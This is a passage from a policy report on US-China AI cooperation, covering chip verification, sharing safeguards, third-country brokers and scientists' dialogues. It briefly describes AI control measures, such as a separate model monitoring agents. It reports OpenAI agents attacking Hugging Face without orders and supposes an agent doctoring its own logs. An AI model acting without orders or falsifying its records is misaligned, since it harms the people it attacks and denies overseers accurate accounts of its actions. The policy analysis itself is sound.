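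Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and testing, though they don't rule out cooperation on the latter. Verification research also has a Cold War precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests. However, the ranking considers only risks, so it could favor work with almost no benefit, such as negotiating a standard that repeats what every laboratory already does.

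#### Tests, incident reports and safeguards

Testing methods need the most care of the three subjects now under discussion between Washington and Beijing. Testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model to find out how dangerous it could be, and the techniques they use can also improve models. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. The two governments could still discuss how to stop test questions from leaking into training data, or how to report uncertainty in results. Some testing software, such as the Inspect platform from Britain's AI Security Institute, is already free to the public, so discussing it with Chinese engineers reveals little.

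Incident reports are the easiest of the three to share because they mostly fall under protocols, and private reports would add information that neither side has now. The main exception is a report that describes an unpatched software flaw, as in the Chengdu example.

Safeguards against misuse can be shared only in part. A laboratory can disclose that it uses a second model to block requests for help with biological weapons without disclosing exactly what that model detects. Those details would help people evade the filter, and a list of forbidden biology would itself guide an attacker. Better safeguards may also allow a company to release a powerful model that it would otherwise have held back. Since users can often strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, the most useful exchanges with Chinese developers would be about protections that users cannot remove.

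### What America told the Soviet Union about nuclear locks

American officials faced a similar choice in the early 1960s over permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. Documents from the National Security Archive show that officials feared an ally might seize an American weapon or a deranged person might try to fire one. The United States did not develop the locks with the Soviet Union in mind. President John F. Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit the locks.

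Telling Moscow about the locks on American nuclear weapons would make an unauthorised Soviet launch less likely, but too much detail might help someone defeat a lock or reveal how the warhead worked. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Washington shared the basic designs, which were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information. A country with its own weapons engineers could work out the rest.

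The precedent supports sharing ideas more than finished systems. Without handing over its code, an American laboratory could tell a Chinese one that it uses a separate model to watch each agent and cut off the agent's network access when the agent breaks a rule. Some AI safety methods are harder to share without revealing secrets. A technique for reading a model's internal states may be hard to explain without describing how the model is built. Later nuclear locks posed a similar problem because they were more closely tied to the design of the warhead.

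Politics can end even limited exchanges. American and Chinese nuclear scientists began working together in 1994 on storing and monitoring nuclear material, but the programme ended in 1999 amid American accusations of Chinese spying.

### What each side could check

Most promises to limit AI development would have to be checked through chips, which are easier to count than programs. The methods closest to use were designed for American export controls, so they check foreign buyers on behalf of the US government. No agreement lets the US or China inspect the other's AI data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts ten methods by how established and effective they are. The table combines some of these with more ambitious proposals.

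| Method | What it can show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on customers and shipping papers | Who claims to have bought the chips | In use |
| Visits to data centres | Which chips are there that day | In use for exports, but costly |
| Timing a chip's replies to a signal | Roughly where a running chip is | Developed by Nvidia, not yet required by law |
| Recalling random chips at short notice | Whether the owner still has them nearby | Proposal |
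| Comparing electricity use with declared chips | Whether a known site has extra chips | Proposal |
| Hardware that reports or limits its own use | What kind of work the chips are doing | Research, possibly years from use |
| Audits by accredited private firms | Whether companies' records are true | Proposal, as no accreditation system exists |

#### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If an owner has secretly sold 5% of its chips, a random sample of n chips has about a 1 − 0.95^n chance of including at least one missing chip. A sample of 59 would expose the sale about 95% of the time. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

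This works only if the inspectors can recognise a real chip. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the men fooled inspectors with dummy servers that carried real-looking serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs. They also suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or consulate.

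Timing a chip's replies is a cheaper way to check its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that proves its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 5-millisecond round trip must be within about 500 km. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in China, whose southern coast is nearly 2,000 km away. A slow reply proves much less, because the traffic may have taken a long route or the owner may have delayed it deliberately. An owner could also take control of the server and fake the timing. The method cannot find a chip that smugglers divert before anyone has installed it.

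The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called compulsory chip tracking "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, says Nvidia told him privately that it could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since said that it will require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for exported advanced chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass.

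A treaty would also have to cover Huawei's chips, and American law cannot force Huawei to make them report their location. China is also suspicious of American tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip.

#### Checking what the chips do

A chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a forbidden computation from a permitted one. Nuclear inspectors, however, can look for radioactive material.

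Monitoring electricity use helps a little in detecting undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing a site's power draw with what its declared chips should need. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s needs about 10 megawatts, so if it drew 15 megawatts, inspectors would have reason to look for another 5,000 chips. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work.

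More precise checks need hardware that records or limits its own use, and each side would suspect hardware the other designed. Some researchers therefore want to record the data going in and out of a group of chips, using equipment that works without a processor both sides trust. Developing the equipment jointly might increase trust, but a partner could hide a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

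### How far a verified agreement could go

The most ambitious plan is a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and believe that superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction. They would introduce the agreement in stages and admit that the political will for the full version does not exist.

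The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. Any group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, and this ban would be enforced partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might leak secrets.

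The hardest part would be finding undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates what outsiders could see of sites of different sizes. The table adds how long each site would take to reach the 10^24 limit, assuming that each H100 averages 40% of its full speed of 990 trillion calculations a second.

| Hidden H100s | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 |
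|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually find | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Little, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months |

A site that satellites would probably miss could break the limit within a month. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could hide even some sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be impossible to trace to an owner.

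A developer could break the limit without reaching the frontier, though. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, which would take 1,000 hidden chips about 19 months. The low limit gives inspectors a margin of safety, but that margin shrinks as researchers learn to train better models with less compute. The proposed research ban is meant to slow this progress, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on chip use cannot rule out research in secret data centres.

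For now, verification is much better suited to narrower promises, such as declaring the largest data centres and letting inspectors count their chips. Even these would require each country to give its rival more access than it has ever agreed to.

### A pledge that nobody can fully check

The pledge to keep humans in major military decisions, which Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit, is much harder to check than a number of chips. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

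If the two governments agreed to a strict rule that a named officer must approve every attack on a target, some parts of the rule would be easier to check than others.

| Claim | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|
| The army has ordered its officers to approve every attack | Yes, if it publishes the order, though not whether officers obey |
| A weapon's software waits for approval | Partly, in a demonstration, but engineers could change the software the next day |
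| An officer approved a particular strike | Only from records that the attacker holds and could alter |
| The officer had enough time and information to refuse | Hardly at all |

The last claim matters most. If one officer had worked without a break to review the 1,000-odd Iranian targets that the Pentagon's Maven system helped select in a day, he or she would have had less than 90 seconds for each. An army could record an approval for every target even if the machine had in effect made the choice. To tell who made it, outsiders would need to see the officer's screen, the quality of the intelligence and how often officers reject the machine's advice. An army is unlikely to show a rival this during a war.

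Supporters can still argue that the pledge is worth having. Neither army wants weapons that could start a war by mistake, so each has reasons to keep the promise even when nobody is watching. If each also expects the other to keep it, both feel less pressure to automate quickly. This is the assurance game described earlier. The pledge also gives military lawyers and cautious officers something to cite when a colleague wants to remove the approval step, and it gives diplomats a reason to ask about particular weapons.

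A Cold War precedent offers both camps some support. In 1958, the Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, despite doubts about whether either could detect cheating. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research centre CNA, reports that the moratorium lasted nearly three years, under two US presidents, before the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Far fewer nuclear tests took place during the moratorium, but it ended once one side preferred to test.

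Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. A pledge on military AI could similarly restrain the more open country and leave the more secretive one free. Congress, reporters and whistleblowers might expose American cheating, but China has no comparable checks on its army. The temptation to cheat would be greatest in a fast-moving battle, when a machine that can act without an officer's approval may win.

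Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on the weapon. A pledge about nuclear launches is fairly credible even without inspections, because neither president gains much by letting a machine decide. Pledges about drones or missile defence are far less credible because reacting a few seconds faster can determine who survives.

### What China does at home

How a government treats a danger at home is some evidence of how seriously it would take an international agreement on it. China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does at the federal level, but most of its binding rules concern what chatbots say. It has had an approval system for public AI services since 2023 and has required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks, mostly about political content, discrimination and people's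 legal rights. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call in general terms for more monitoring of AI risks.

These rules let Chinese officials stop a public release, a power their American counterparts mostly lack. Chinese officials could use the same system to demand tests for hacking or weapons skills. But the 2023 rules don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they would not have covered the two OpenAI intrusions of 2026, which both began in internal tests.

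China's measures against more extreme dangers are mostly voluntary. In 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments drafted by a think tank under the industry ministry. Bucknall and colleagues compare these commitments to Western developers' safety frameworks. The revised national framework of September 2025 warns about loss of control but is not binding. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing extreme risks, with tests for dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons. DeepSeek included safety tests of its R1 model in a paper in *Nature* that September.

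Safety practices at most companies are weaker. By Anthropic's count, few leading laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 despite the model's hacking ability. American companies have released models that are better at hacking, but they can still change or withdraw those that run on their own computers.

Chinese officials and researchers have worked on AI safety at home, so it is hard to argue that China's interest in the subject is only a diplomatic tactic. This record is weaker evidence that Beijing would accept limits that would hold back its own AI development. A binding Chinese rule that delayed a leading model because of its hacking or biological capabilities would be much stronger evidence.

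## Governments and international bodies as brokers

The United States and China have few ways to check each other's promises about AI, and after a serious dispute they may stop talking. A third country or an international body could help with either problem, but only if both governments were willing to use it.

A credible broker can reach people with authority on both sides, understands the technology well enough to describe it accurately, and keeps what it hears confidential. It can have its own interests in the outcome, as long as neither side sees them as hostile. In 1970 and 1971 President Yahya Khan of Pakistan carried messages between Richard Nixon and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, and then helped hide Henry Kissinger's first trip to Beijing from the press. Pakistan wanted American and Chinese support against India, and neither power minded. But Nixon said little about the Pakistani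 army's killings in what is now Bangladesh, partly to protect the channel.

Brokers do several different jobs, and a country may be good at one and useless at another.

| Task | What the broker needs most | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting talks | A place where both sides are willing to be seen | Switzerland, for the US-China AI talks of 2024 |
| Carrying messages | Access and discretion | Pakistan, 1970–71 |
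| Proposing terms | A sense of what each side could accept | UN Secretary-General U Thant, 1962 |
| Certifying facts | Technical skill and access to the evidence | The International Atomic Energy Agency, for nuclear material |

A broker can propose terms from a distance, but it needs access to verify compliance. During the Cuban missile crisis, U Thant proposed that Soviet ships stay away from the American blockade line and that American ships avoid confronting them. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed. But when the UN offered to confirm that the missiles had left Cuba, Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors in, and American aircraft photographed the missiles on the decks of Soviet ships instead.

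### Technological swing states

Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics makes the most developed argument that middle powers can broker between Washington and Beijing on AI. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) starts from the fact that nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer. The usual methods produce plausible explanations after the fact, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep their models secret.

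Regulators rely on procedures they can check, such as tests, audits and certificates. Tran compares them to drug regulators, who approve medicines based on trials without knowing exactly how the medicines work. This shifts authority from the people who built the model to the institutions that check it. The United States and China cannot verify each other's AI, so a third country with technical skill and a good reputation can certify claims and translate between rival sets of rules. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states", which have considerable technical and political capacity but cannot force rules on others.

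Tran describes three strategies and illustrates each with one country. South Korea uses delay and hedging, postponing a choice between the two powers to keep both options open. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while the United States is its main ally. After the United States imposed export controls in 2022, South Korea won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China.

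This is good evidence that South Korea had leverage, but it was bargaining for its own companies rather than mediating. Its leverage was also limited. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would withdraw the waivers, and it later replaced them with permission that South Korea's chipmakers must renew each year. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule as a gain, but the Trump administration never enforced the rule.

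Singapore practises selective alignment, working with different powers on different subjects. It published a Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, and its certification schemes draw on standards from the OECD, the International Organization for Standardization and South-East Asia. Much of the region's data passes through Singapore's cables and data centres, so its rules influence its neighbours. This role is closer to brokerage, but the parties Singapore connects are mostly companies and regional regulators. Tran gives no case in which Washington or Beijing accepted a Singaporean audit of the other's AI.

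India practises what Tran calls normative intermediation, which means changing what a debate is about. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, India shifted the discussion of AI from security and precaution towards development and inclusion, and Tran argues that later negotiations adopted this language. A country that can do this can help write a declaration that the US and China will both sign, but it is less clear how it would help them settle a dispute over an AI agent in a hospital network.

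The theory also has a problem at its central step, because a model too opaque for American experts to judge is too opaque for Singaporean ones. A third country could still check a developer's procedures, but doing so properly would require access to laboratories and data centres, which only the United States and China can grant. Mistrust makes an outside certifier more useful, but it also makes each side less willing to admit one. Drug regulators avoid this problem because they can withhold approval until a medicine's maker hands over the evidence.

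Tran regards the paper as an initial exploration and does not offer a full causal theory or assume that the three governments planned their strategies. The paper is most convincing as an account of how middle powers protect their own freedom of action. Clear evidence for its larger claim would be a case in which Washington or Beijing changed a decision because a third country had vouched for the other.

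#### Pressure to choose a side

Swing states are also becoming less free to move between the United States and China. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. South Korea and Singapore joined at the start. India did not, though *Pax Silica signals US shift from chips to full AI stack* reports that an American official called it a "highly strategic potential partner". On 15 November 2026 all three signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure, along with Britain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and others, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

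China has its own coalition, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In August the State Department drafted a letter warning partners that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with it. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read, according to The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter. At the time, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

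A country can sign an American declaration on supply chains and still be a good host for talks with China. Pakistan belonged to American military alliances in 1971, when it helped arrange talks between the United States and China. But if Washington punishes countries for having close ties to both sides, fewer will have the access that brokers need.

In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) wants middle powers to build their own AI safety institutions, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states share its costs and equipment, and to keep trying to involve both superpowers. But he expects most of them to align with Silicon Valley first, because they run their infrastructure on American technology and deeply distrust Beijing. If he is right, China will see many of the most technically skilled countries as part of the American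 side.

### Singapore

Singapore has done more than any other small state to bring American and Chinese AI researchers together. In April 2025 it hosted a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of leading American developers and scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The conference produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. The Consensus also identifies areas where rivals benefit from sharing research, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

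The consensus shows that Singapore can host a conference and help draft a joint document. But the participants wrote about research and did not commit their governments to anything. The conference is also a poor guide to how Singapore would perform in a crisis, when it would have to deal with officials who have secrets to protect.

Singapore has regular access to both governments through a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*. Its AI safety institute has run joint tests with foreign counterparts. Singapore also has experience hosting delicate meetings. It hosted Trump and Kim Jong Un of North Korea in 2018, and American and Chinese defence ministers attend its annual security conference.

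Singapore's interests are harder to separate from its role as a broker. It needs American chips, which the November licensing rule now restricts, and Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal, is based there. If Singapore proposed terms on anything involving compute, American officials might suspect that it wanted looser controls.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told Parliament in September 2026 that the government was considering an invitation to join WAICO. 蕃新聞's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports, quotes analysts for and against joining. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian thought membership could give Singapore more say over AI standards if the organisation proved independent. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy thought it could help Singapore get technology it cannot develop itself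 and rely less on America. Analysts also warned that joining could lead to American technology sanctions. Belonging to both groups would therefore be ideal for a would-be broker if Washington tolerated it, but damaging otherwise.

### Britain since Bletchley

Britain's claim to be a broker rests on the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited China despite criticism at home, and China, the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. But China took no part in an agreement on testing new models that Britain, the United States and other partners reached on the second day.

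In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) argued that Britain had acted as a bridge between Washington and Beijing and should build on that role. He noted that Chinese leaders had praised the summit and that Britain had enough expertise to judge which technical exchanges were too risky. He suggested agreements on preparing for emergencies, a system for checking that dangerous models are safe, and funding for independent research into verification.

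Britain has become more competent since then but less plausible as a go-between. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. It also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it more work on crime and national security. Few other governments could have matched the institute's work with CAISI testing Kimi K3. But a Chinese official reading the results would see them as two allies' assessment of a Chinese product rather than a neutral one.

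Britain is valuable mainly for certifying findings to the United States. American officials would probably believe a British finding that a Chinese AI agent had malfunctioned rather than followed orders, and might believe it sooner than the same finding from Singapore. China would have less reason to trust a British finding about an American agent. Some facts may therefore need two certifiers working from the same evidence, one trusted by the United States and one by China.

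### Switzerland and the Gulf states

Switzerland is the obvious host. The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva, and the Swiss government is a partner in the AI for Good summit that the UN's telecoms agency holds there. Switzerland has long experience of working discreetly between enemies, and has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. It also has two strong technical universities, in Zurich and Lausanne. Its main interest is to remain useful as a host, which neither side has reason to fear.

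The Crypto AG affair counts against Switzerland as a neutral certifier of technology. For decades, the Swiss company sold governments around the world encryption machines rigged by its secret owners, the CIA and West German intelligence. The full story came out in 2020, and a Swiss inquiry found that the country's own intelligence service had known since 1993. Chinese officials would have good reason to inspect any Swiss device meant to monitor their data centres.

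The Gulf states are better at carrying messages. Qatar hosted years of talks between the United States and the Taliban, and the UAE has arranged prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. Their rulers can keep a secret and reach a president quickly. The UAE also has direct experience with AI, as it develops its own models and is building some of the world's largest data centres.

But those data centres need American chips. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, had to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Washington has since relaxed its chip curbs on the UAE after Emirati support in the war with Iran, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The UAE could still pass a message from Washington to Beijing, but after such a reward it would be badly placed to judge whether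 an American company was telling the truth.

### The United Nations

The UN has the broadest membership but the least ability to compel either power. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. It summarises research but does not prescribe policy. The dialogue, where governments and others discuss AI, first met in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that neither body can produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

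The panel could still be useful because a report by scientists from many countries gives negotiators a shared account of the evidence, written by neither government. Climate negotiators have relied on such reports since 1990. But the panel studies published research and has no right to inspect a model or a data centre. If the two governments disagreed about what had happened in an incident, the panel could investigate only if they gave it the records.

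The United States does not share China's wish to put the UN at the centre of AI governance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that America rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The following February the General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. American scientists can still sit on the panel, but given this opposition the current administration is unlikely to use its findings in a dispute.

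Smaller UN bodies may have an easier time because less of their work looks like governing. Teo sits with American and Chinese members on an AI for Good commission set up by the UN's telecoms agency. The commission gives people a place to meet, and that may be all the UN can offer the two powers for now.

### Can China's AI organisation be neutral?

China proposed WAICO in July 2025. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports that Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn, after Trump had flown home, as a way to make AI a "public good". Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets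 with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. By 12 August China counted 38 founding states, none of them in the G7 or the European Union.

The organisation's members are fairly equal under its formal rules. Each has one vote on the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Any state may apply to join. The agreement covers only civilian AI, so it excludes military decisions, one of the subjects on which the United States and China most need help.

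The voting rules could let very few countries make decisions early on. The council needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum. With 38 members, that means 26, and 18 of them could pass a decision. But the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that WAICO could then work like a bilateral arrangement. With three members, two make a quorum and their two votes are enough to pass a decision. China ratified first, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), and Vesti.ru reported on 18 November that the Russian government had accepted the agreement. If few others follow, China and Russia could make the organisation's decisions by themselves.

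Formal votes also matter less than who prepares the decisions and who pays. Anna Sytnik (2026), writing in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, notes that WAICO's secretariat will be in Shanghai and that the organisation has no permanent, independent scientific body, although it intends to work on technical standards. It may accept money from governments, companies and individuals, and the agreement neither limits any one donor's share nor requires a public register of gifts. China has already promised developing countries 5,000 training places. Sytnik belongs to an expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, so she is unlikely to be hostile to WAICO. But she thinks it has yet to prove that it is truly multilateral, and asks whether it could become a bargaining chip in China's dealings with America.

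WAICO's early meetings have not helped its prospects as a broker. At its first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian foreign ministry official blamed American and Israeli military AI for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in Iran, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran was entitled to raise this, but American officials would not expect a fair hearing there.

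An organisation headquartered in one rival's country can still be neutral. The United States hosts the UN and has long been its largest funder, yet the Soviet Union used it throughout the Cold War. But the Soviets had a veto from the beginning, and the United States, which has not joined WAICO, has no comparable protection there. An independent scientific body, a cap on Chinese funding and some members from the American camp would make WAICO more credible. It could then help China and developing countries agree on standards, and perhaps tell Washington what many of them want. It would still have a basic defect as a broker between Washington and Beijing, because China created it.

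### Whether brokers are needed

Trump and Xi arranged the 2026 talks directly, without a broker, and their incident channel needs no third country. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" the day before Trump, in Shenzhen, rejected "globalist regulation" of AI. Carney's concern did not change the American position.

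Trump's remark is a serious obstacle to any broker that wants to write rules, but it matters little to one that only provides a venue or passes on messages. His own administration's trade negotiators met China's in third countries throughout 2025, in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur.

Supporters of brokers can also reply that brokers matter most when leaders fall out, because that is when an arrangement that depends on Trump and Xi getting along will be weakest. The record supports this for countries that host talks. The Geneva meeting of May 2025 took place when American tariffs on Chinese goods stood at 145%, and it produced the first truce. After the balloon incident of February 2023, Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Vienna that May and in Malta in September, which helped to prepare Biden's summit with Xi. In each case, meeting on neutral ground meant that neither government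 had to visit the other first.

The evidence for brokers as messengers is weaker. Pakistan mattered in 1971 because the United States and China had no diplomatic relations. Algeria negotiated the release of the American hostages in Iran in 1981, after the United States and Iran had broken off relations. The United States and China now have embassies and several direct lines, and their usual problem is that one side chooses not to answer, which a broker can do little about. In June 2023 both defence ministers attended a security conference in Singapore, but China refused a formal meeting and the two men only shook hands. Regular military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met at Woodside.

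There is no precedent for a third country settling a factual dispute between the two powers about AI. Yet such help could be needed most in these disputes, because a direct line cannot make a suspicious government believe what it hears. Suppose the agent in the Chengdu example had damaged the hospital during a crisis over Taiwan, and Beijing doubted that the agent had acted without orders. The American developer and the hospital could each give their records to a laboratory in Singapore or Switzerland. The agent might have doctored its own logs, but making them match the hospital's separate records would be harder. The laboratory could tell each government whether the records agreed without revealing either side's secrets.

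The laboratory could check whether the records supported the American account of the incident, though it could not prove what an intelligence agency had or had not ordered. To finish the check within days, it would need staff whom both governments had vetted, secure computers, and an agreement on what records each side would supply. The two governments would have to arrange all this while they were still on good terms.

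## Scientists, think tanks and companies as brokers

Private citizens can keep talking when their governments refuse to, but they cannot make promises for them. They need the same access, technical knowledge and discretion as a third country acting as a broker, and officials also have to work out whom these citizens speak for. If an American professor brings Beijing a proposal, Chinese officials will want to know whether the White House has heard it too.

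### What the Pugwash conferences achieved

Twenty-two people from ten countries, almost all of them scientists, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957 to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Seven were American, three were Soviet and one, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, was Chinese. The Pugwash conferences have continued since. Participants attend as individuals, meet in private, and may not name the speaker when they repeat what they hear. During the Cold War many of them also advised their governments, so they could test an argument on the other side's experts and report the objections to their own government.

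In the best-known example, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued at a conference in India in 1964 that missile defences would drive both superpowers to build more missiles. Most of their Soviet colleagues found it odd to object to a defensive weapon, and Premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected the argument when he met President Johnson in 1967. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

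The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who drew on Soviet archives and interviews for his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that meetings between scientists helped change Soviet minds. In his account, outsiders found it hard to reach Soviet leaders, but an idea that reached them could quickly become policy because power was so centralised. The cost of missile defences and the wish for détente also favoured the treaty, so how much the scientists contributed is uncertain.

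Some Pugwash ideas reached heads of government without becoming policy. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed seismic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy, but the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Their 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, so they did not need the black boxes to enforce it.

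Pugwash contacts could also carry messages. In 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, sent an American offer to North Vietnam through two go-betweens, a French biologist he knew from Pugwash and a friend of Ho Chi Minh. They could reach the North Vietnamese leadership, but the attempt failed that autumn, partly because American aircraft kept bombing the area around Hanoi, which the go-betweens had no power to stop.

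Chinese scientists stopped attending after 1960, as Beijing fell out with Moscow, and returned only in the mid-1980s.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest counterpart to Pugwash in AI is a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Four computer scientists founded it in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Unlike Pugwash, the series focuses mainly on public statements.

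| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI, and registration of large models and training runs |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that other countries can verify, and AI that is safe by design |
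| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the most specific. It lists five things no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about these dangers. It also asks developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders. This came close to the fourth red line, and whether it crossed the line depends on how much harm counts as serious. Neither government has adopted the list as law.

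In Venice, the scientists turned to how governments could enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks developers of the most capable models to present a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the system is safe. It also asks states to keep safety work separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

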